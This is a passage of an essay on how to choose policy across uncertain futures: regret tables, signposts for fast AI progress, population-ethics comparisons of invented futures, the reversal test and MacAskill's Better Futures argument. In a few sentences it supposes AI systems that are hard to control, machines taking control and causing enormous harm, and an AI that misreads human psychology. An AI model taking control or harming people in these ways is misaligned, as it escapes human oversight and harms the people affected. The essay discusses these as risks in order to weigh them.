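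Removing either of the first two futures does not change the choice of policy. With these scores, the transhumanist future has no influence on that choice because all three policies do about equally well in it. The choice depends on the extreme futures, which scenario writers most often leave out. The ten worlds of Haqq-Misra and colleagues, for example, exclude extinction, so a regret table based on them would have no column for the worst case.

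A rule that avoids probabilities therefore still needs a judgement about which futures are probable enough to list. It may be more honest to ask what someone would have to believe for each policy to be best. Suppose AI is certain to advance fast, and let q be the probability that it is hard to control. If policies are compared by their average scores, pressing ahead is best when q is below about 36%, preparing is best between 36% and 58%, and halting is best above that. Two advisers who put q at 40% and 55% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both would choose to prepare. If they put it at 30% and 40%, the disagreement is worth investigating because they would choose different policies.

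### Signposts

The middle policy in the table relies on warnings from signposts, which are observable events chosen in advance to trigger a change of plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest two for AI: systems that complete several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Either would require planners to revise assumptions that depend on a long wait. Planners would use other signposts for other decisions. Employment policy, for example, would respond to actual job losses rather than to laboratory results.

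A useful signpost must be specific enough that people can't argue about whether it has appeared. The 50% figure doesn't yet meet that standard. OpenAI found that agents completed 46% of certain research tasks unaided, which looks close to 50%, but that is a success rate on the tasks researchers chose to hand over, not a share of all research. Companies are best placed to measure the real share, but Sarma and colleagues note that competition and fear of regulation may make them reluctant to publish it.

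Signposts can help people agree on policy even when their probabilities stay far apart. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of cases where an intelligence explosion is coming and in 20% of cases where it isn't. On seeing it, someone who began at 20%, roughly Erdil's figure, should move to 50%, and someone who began at 50% should move to 80%. Both would then think an explosion at least as likely as not, so both would support a policy that takes effect at even odds. If the sign failed to appear by the time it was due, they should fall to about 6% and 20%.

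The warning also has to come early enough. In Chan and colleagues' example, AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months, so an official who reviewed the evidence once a year might check only once during the acceleration. Sarma and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring of several indicators. A slow transhumanist change would allow far more time, since lower death rates among treated people would be visible decades before anyone reached 150. For a fast singularity, governments would need to decide beforehand who has the authority to slow AI development and what to do when the warning sign appears, because negotiating an international agreement could easily take longer than 17 months.

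## Which future would be better, and by whose standard?

People who agreed on every fact and probability could still rank futures in opposite orders, because ethical theories differ on what makes an outcome good. Anyone who fills in a regret table has to take a side when deciding what makes one outcome worth 75 and another 40.

### Three invented futures

Suppose a number can express how well a person's life is going, with 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Now compare three invented futures:

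- a plateau with 10 billion people at welfare 5
- an upload society with 1 trillion people at welfare 3
- an enhanced society with 5 billion people at welfare 9

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill describe several ways to evaluate populations of different sizes. The total view adds up everyone's welfare. On a critical-level view, a life adds value if its welfare is above some positive level and subtracts value if its welfare is below it. Variable-value views combine the total and the average. The table applies these views and a simple average, where N is the population size.

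| Standard | Plateau | Uploads | Enhanced | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 billion | 3 trillion | 45 billion | Uploads |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 9 | Enhanced |
| Critical level of 2 | 30 billion | 1 trillion | 35 billion | Uploads |
| Critical level of 4 | 10 billion | −1 trillion | 25 billion | Enhanced |
| Variable value: average × N/(N + 10 billion) | 2.5 | 2.97 | 3 | Enhanced, narrowly |

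On the total view, the uploads would still come first if their welfare fell to 0.06, which is barely better than not existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Critical-level views avoid it, but a critical level of 4 has the odd result that the upload society is worse than an empty world, even though every upload has a life worth living.

The plateau never comes first in the table, but it could if it lasted longer. If the upload society collapsed after ten years and the plateau lasted a thousand, the plateau's total over time would be 50 trillion, compared with 30 trillion for the upload society.

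### What other theories would need to know

Someone who cares mainly about people who already exist would need to know how many of them would live to see each future. An enhanced society that arrived in 300 years would not benefit them unless medicine kept them alive until then. The upload society might arrive sooner, but its value to them would depend on whether an upload is the same person as the original. If an upload is only a copy and the scan destroys the brain, uploading would kill them.

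Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would need to know how welfare is distributed. Suppose 1% of the uploads have welfare of −10 and the rest have about 3.13. The average is still 3, but 10 billion uploads are suffering badly, as many as the plateau's whole population. Someone who thinks preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness might rank the upload society last.

Baum and colleagues add several other standards. Some philosophers value the survival and flourishing of humanity, regardless of how many people there are, and they would have to decide whether uploads count as human. Others think ignorance makes a life worse, which matters if people live in virtual worlds they mistake for reality. Counting animal welfare could also change the ranking. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and Baum and colleagues think it plausible that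 farm animals suffer so much that the present world has negative value overall. A plateau that kept factory farming might therefore have negative total value, whereas uploads would not need to farm animals for food.

The welfare scores depend on what makes a life go well. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the main theories (pleasant experience, getting what one wants, and a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship) have similar practical implications today, because money, education and health usually make a life better by all three. The implications could be very different for a civilisation able to design minds. A being in permanent bliss, with no friends and no understanding of anything, might score 9 on the first theory and close to 0 on the third.

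### Bostrom's case for posthuman lives

Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* makes a case for enhancement that doesn't depend on adding up welfare. He argues that people have access to only a small part of the possible range of thoughts, feelings and ways of living. A chimpanzee cannot understand what it would gain from philosophy, and people may be equally unable to imagine what posthuman lives would offer.

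Bostrom draws on the philosopher David Lewis to explain why anyone should care about goods they cannot imagine. Lewis held roughly that something is valuable to a person if they would want to desire it once they were fully acquainted with it and thinking clearly. Some posthuman goods might meet that test, so we could already value them without knowing it. Bostrom concludes that people should have the opportunity to explore posthuman ways of living, provided there is global security and wide access.

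This is a good reason to explore, but the unexplored range presumably includes terrible ways of living as well as wonderful ones. Enhancement could change people's standards along with their abilities. If a treatment made someone both colder and happier about being cold, their later approval would be poor evidence that the change was an improvement.

### Four objections to changing human nature

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that equal rights depend on a shared human nature. People differ in strength, intelligence and beauty, but they have come to accept that they share something more important. If some families bred children with much greater abilities, both the enhanced and the unenhanced might stop believing this. Laws could still declare everyone equal, but an enhanced majority or elite might see no reason to keep them.

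Transhumanists can reply that societies have extended rights to people they once considered inferior, and that rights need not depend on having ordinary human abilities. So equality could survive enhancement. But past campaigners for equality were able to argue that the supposed differences were false or trivial, whereas the differences created by enhancement would be real and large.

In *The Future of Human Nature*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that children can question and reject how their parents raised them, but they cannot undo a genetic choice their parents made. They may then find it harder to see their lives as their own, or to see themselves as their parents' equals. He accepts genetic treatment of serious disease because the future person would presumably agree to it.

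Children never choose their own genes, but Habermas objects to another person choosing them, which does not happen in natural reproduction. The objection seems strongest when parents select for a particular career or talent, and weaker for traits useful in almost any life, such as a good memory. It does not apply to adults who take a drug against ageing.

The philosopher Michael Sandel argues in *The Case against Perfection* that people should treat talents and children partly as gifts. His strongest argument concerns solidarity. Successful people have reason to share with others because they know their abilities depend a lot on luck. If parents could choose those abilities, a child's disadvantages would begin to look like the parents' fault, and successful people might feel they owed others less. Some of this could happen even if the tests used to choose abilities worked poorly, since people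 can blame parents for refusing a test that would have made almost no difference.

Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, argues in *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (2003) that activities are worthwhile partly because we do them ourselves. Someone who trains for a race understands how the effort led to the result, whereas a drug could produce the result, or just the satisfaction, without the effort. Kass also thinks that knowing life is short makes people take it seriously and invest in their children. The first point would also apply to a world in which machines did everything worth doing. The second is less convincing, because people with a life expectancy of 79 do not seem less serious than their ancestors, whose life expectancy was about half that. A life of 500 years might be different, though, especially if people in powerful positions never retired.

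Religious traditions have their own reasons to object. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". He signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers and capital in the industrial age. The date invites a comparison between AI and the Industrial Revolution. An earlier Vatican document, *Dignitas Personae* (2008), rejects genetic engineering for purposes other than medical treatment. It warns that such engineering would encourage a eugenic mentality and stigmatise people who lacked the favoured traits, an argument that would also appeal to many secular critics.

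### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. They cite a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among those with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% chose the more reliable option.

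The test is to ask anyone who thinks that raising some quantity would have bad consequences overall whether lowering it would be bad too. If they say yes, they have to explain why the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few possible levels can have that property, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one did. If they cannot explain it, status quo bias becomes a likely reason for their view. For instance, someone who opposed raising life expectancy from 79 to 85 would have to say why 73 would also be worse.

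Bostrom and Ord use intelligence as their main example, assume that the method is medically safe, and consider four explanations an opponent might give:

- **Evolution has already found the best level.** This may be true of the size of the heart relative to the body. But abstract reasoning is more useful now than it was on the savanna, food is plentiful enough to supply a larger brain, and evolution favours reproduction rather than happiness.
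- **The transition would cost too much.** Schools might need new curricula, but that is a one-off cost, whereas the benefits would be permanent.
- **The risk is too great.** Unexpected results could be good as well as bad. A group of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen music or poetry. Greater intelligence might also help people to prevent other disasters.
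- **We have no duty to create better-off people.** Even so, existing people could benefit from becoming cleverer themselves, or from a younger generation that found more cures.

The reply about risk is the weakest. Bostrom and Ord are right that uncertainty alone does not favour the status quo, but some losses are permanent, and people can usually get a postponed benefit later. This is a reason to start with small, reversible changes even if the average result looks good.

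Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with transition costs. Suppose a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and scientists offer a safe gene therapy that exactly offsets the loss. Most people would accept it. Years later, the poison disappears, and everyone will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning unless somebody acts. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise in that case, it would also have been good to raise it if the water had never been poisoned.

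### Replies to the reversal test

Preferring what already exists may sometimes be rational. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel discusses the view that people have reason to favour existing things of value over possible replacements. Parents would not exchange their child for a slightly more talented one, and nobody would call this a mistake. Someone who feels the same way about humanity could oppose both raising and lowering human abilities without claiming that the present level is the best possible. This argument is stronger against replacing people with machines than against curing ageing, because the people cured would still exist.

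Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that opponents can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought.

Bostrom and Ord note that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because the best level is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. The test is therefore a stronger challenge to someone who opposes six extra years of life than to someone who opposes 400. Adding six years at a time might eventually lead to 500, but people would have to repeat the test at each step, and the answer could change.

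Bostrom and Ord's test also concerns consequences. Habermas objects mainly to one person's power over another, so knowing that lower intelligence would be worse does not answer his objection. Bostrom and Ord leave room for moral limits on how people may bring about good results, and they only partly address objections to control.

### Five possible priorities

A standard for judging futures can also guide decisions today. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with time-neutral total utilitarianism, which counts everyone's welfare equally whenever they live. They do not endorse the theory, and some of them reject it. Even people who accepted it could choose among five priorities, depending on the facts:

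| Priority | When it would make sense |
|---|---|
| A. Prevent human extinction | Extinction is avoidable, and smaller catastrophes would make no long-run difference |
| B. Prevent the permanent loss of advanced civilisation | Such catastrophes are avoidable, and survivors would probably not recover |
| C. Bring technological breakthroughs sooner and make them beneficial | People today can influence the breakthroughs |
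| D. Bring space settlement sooner and make it beneficial | People today can influence settlement |
| E. Improve life in the near term | Nothing people do now would predictably change the distant future |

Baum and colleagues doubt E because they see many opportunities to affect catastrophes and new technologies. They also suggest that A may be too narrow. If survivors of a nuclear war might never rebuild industry, the war could destroy most of the long-run future without killing everyone. This conclusion is tentative because it depends on their tentative estimate of the chance of recovery.

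Priorities C and D depend partly on whether delay does lasting harm. A late start doesn't affect a civilisation's final size if growth ends at a fixed limit, such as when every habitable planet is full. But if growth ends at a fixed date, a civilisation that starts late never catches up. The expansion of the universe could set such a date by carrying distant galaxies out of reach.

Even if a civilisation's full size is fixed, reaching it later reduces total welfare over time. A civilisation that lasted a billion years and reached its full size 1,000 years late would lose about one millionth of its total welfare. On the total view, that delay would therefore be worth accepting if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about one in a million.

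If expansion has a fixed end date, delay does serious lasting damage mainly if growth stays exponential right up to that date. A civilisation that doubled in size every century but started 1,000 years late would miss ten doublings, or 99.9% of its final size. But sustained exponential growth is hard to reconcile with the geometry of space, since a civilisation spreading at a constant top speed would grow only with the cube of time. If it had a billion years to expand, the same delay would reduce its final size by only about three millionths. For a total utilitarian, avoiding permanent mistakes should usually matter far more than speed, unless the delay itself makes a catastrophe more likely.

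### Futures worse than extinction

All of this assumes that a larger future is a better one, but welfare can be negative. Baum and colleagues call an experience negative if the person would, other things being equal, prefer to be unconscious, as patients do during surgery. A future in which such experiences outweighed good ones would be worse than extinction on the total view. If the trillion uploads in the invented example each had welfare of −1, their society would score −1 trillion, compared with 0 for an empty planet.

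Baum and colleagues think that human welfare today is clearly positive overall and would probably stay positive without radical technological change, because people adapt to harsh conditions. They cite research that found reasonable life satisfaction even among prostitutes in the slums of Calcutta. Transformative technology could remove this protection. A small group might use it to enslave everyone else, or machines might take control and cause enormous harm. An AI system built to make people happy could make them unhappy because it misunderstood human psychology.

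Uploading could make the worst cases much worse. An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain could experience 1,000 years of suffering in one calendar year, and its owner could restore it from a backup if it died. In such a future, growth, longevity and settlement of space would all multiply the harm, so delaying them would be better.

How much weight these futures deserve depends on how likely they are and on how someone compares suffering with happiness. Suppose a surviving civilisation will be either very good or equally bad. If suffering and happiness count equally, extinction is better only if the bad outcome is more than 50% likely. If suffering counts ten times as much, the threshold falls to about 9%. Few people would accept extinction because of such a calculation, but it gives everyone a reason to prevent the worst futures as well as extinction.

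### Better futures

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter as much as making survival more likely. He expresses the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the chance of avoiding a near-term catastrophe such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and F is the value of the future if humanity avoids one, as a share of the best it could feasibly achieve.

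Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, which is close to his own views. Guaranteeing survival would raise the expected value from 8% to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it from 8% to 80%, which is 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

In general, the ratio of the two gains is S(1 − F)/(F(1 − S)):

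| Chance of survival, S | Value if humanity survives, F | Gain from perfect futures ÷ gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.11 |

The argument therefore fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe is very likely, as MacAskill acknowledges in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*. It also fails for anyone who expects a surviving civilisation to do nearly as well as it could.

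Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons to expect a low F. One is that a single moral mistake could ruin an otherwise excellent future. A civilisation might abolish poverty and disease but treat trillions of conscious digital beings as property, or let whoever first reached other star systems keep them forever.

They illustrate this with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the future is only about 0.03. Fewer than one future in a thousand has more than half of the possible value.

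The result depends heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital beings well would probably also make better decisions about space and population. If the factors were always equal, about 13% of futures would achieve more than half of the possible value. The truth presumably lies between these extremes, so the model shows how F could be low but doesn't help much in estimating it.

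Which future is better also depends on the ethical theory. Civilisation could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so if value rises in proportion to the resources people use well, even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve just one 20-billionth of what is possible. By that standard, the plateau, the upload society and the enhanced society all have almost no value compared with the best future.

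Moorhouse and MacAskill define these shares of value through gambles. If a surviving future is worth only 10% as much as the best one, a person should give up the certainty of that future for an 11% chance of the best one, with extinction otherwise. Many people would refuse that gamble if the certain future were free, peaceful and happy. Someone who would demand at least a 90% chance of the best future is in effect setting F, the surviving future's share of the best one's value, at 90%. If the chance of survival is 80%, they should then consider extinction a larger problem than falling short of the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that near-best futures are usually still hard to reach on theories that set an upper limit on value. On some of these theories, devoting even a tiny share of resources to bad ends would keep a future from being near-best. But people may reasonably trust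 their reaction to the gamble more than a theory with that implication.

### Can anyone make the distant future better?

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is tractability, or how much progress extra work would bring. A problem 36 times larger is not a higher priority if it is also 36 times harder to make progress on. Good effects might fade over the centuries, and it is often unclear which actions would help. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, one reader notes that giving rights to digital beings might protect them from abuse but quickly leave humans outnumbered and powerless.

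Some critics would leave these questions to later generations, who will know more. Forethought replies that the case for waiting is generally overstated. Waiting seems sensible for most questions of population ethics, which nobody has to settle this century, but it is riskier for decisions that could become permanent, such as who controls the first superintelligence or who owns resources in space.

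In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader asks why anyone should aim at a tiny target that they will probably miss instead of steadily improving the society they have. MacAskill's proposal may be closer to steady improvement than the question implies. He does not want to aim at a particular ideal society, partly because past utopian movements did so much harm. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, and society makes major decisions thoughtfully and keeps its options open.

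Another reader objects that the series assumes the future will be good by default. Moorhouse answers that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they consider them very unlikely or unimportant. Including them would make improving the future more valuable and mere survival less valuable.

Owen Cotton-Barratt had questioned the distinction a few months earlier, in a *Discussion Thread* on whether to prioritise survival or the quality of the future. He thought it gave little practical guidance because much work affects both. For example, preventing a small group from using AI to seize power would make permanent disempowerment less likely and help preserve many moral views. Such work is attractive because people can support it without agreeing on which of the three invented futures is best.
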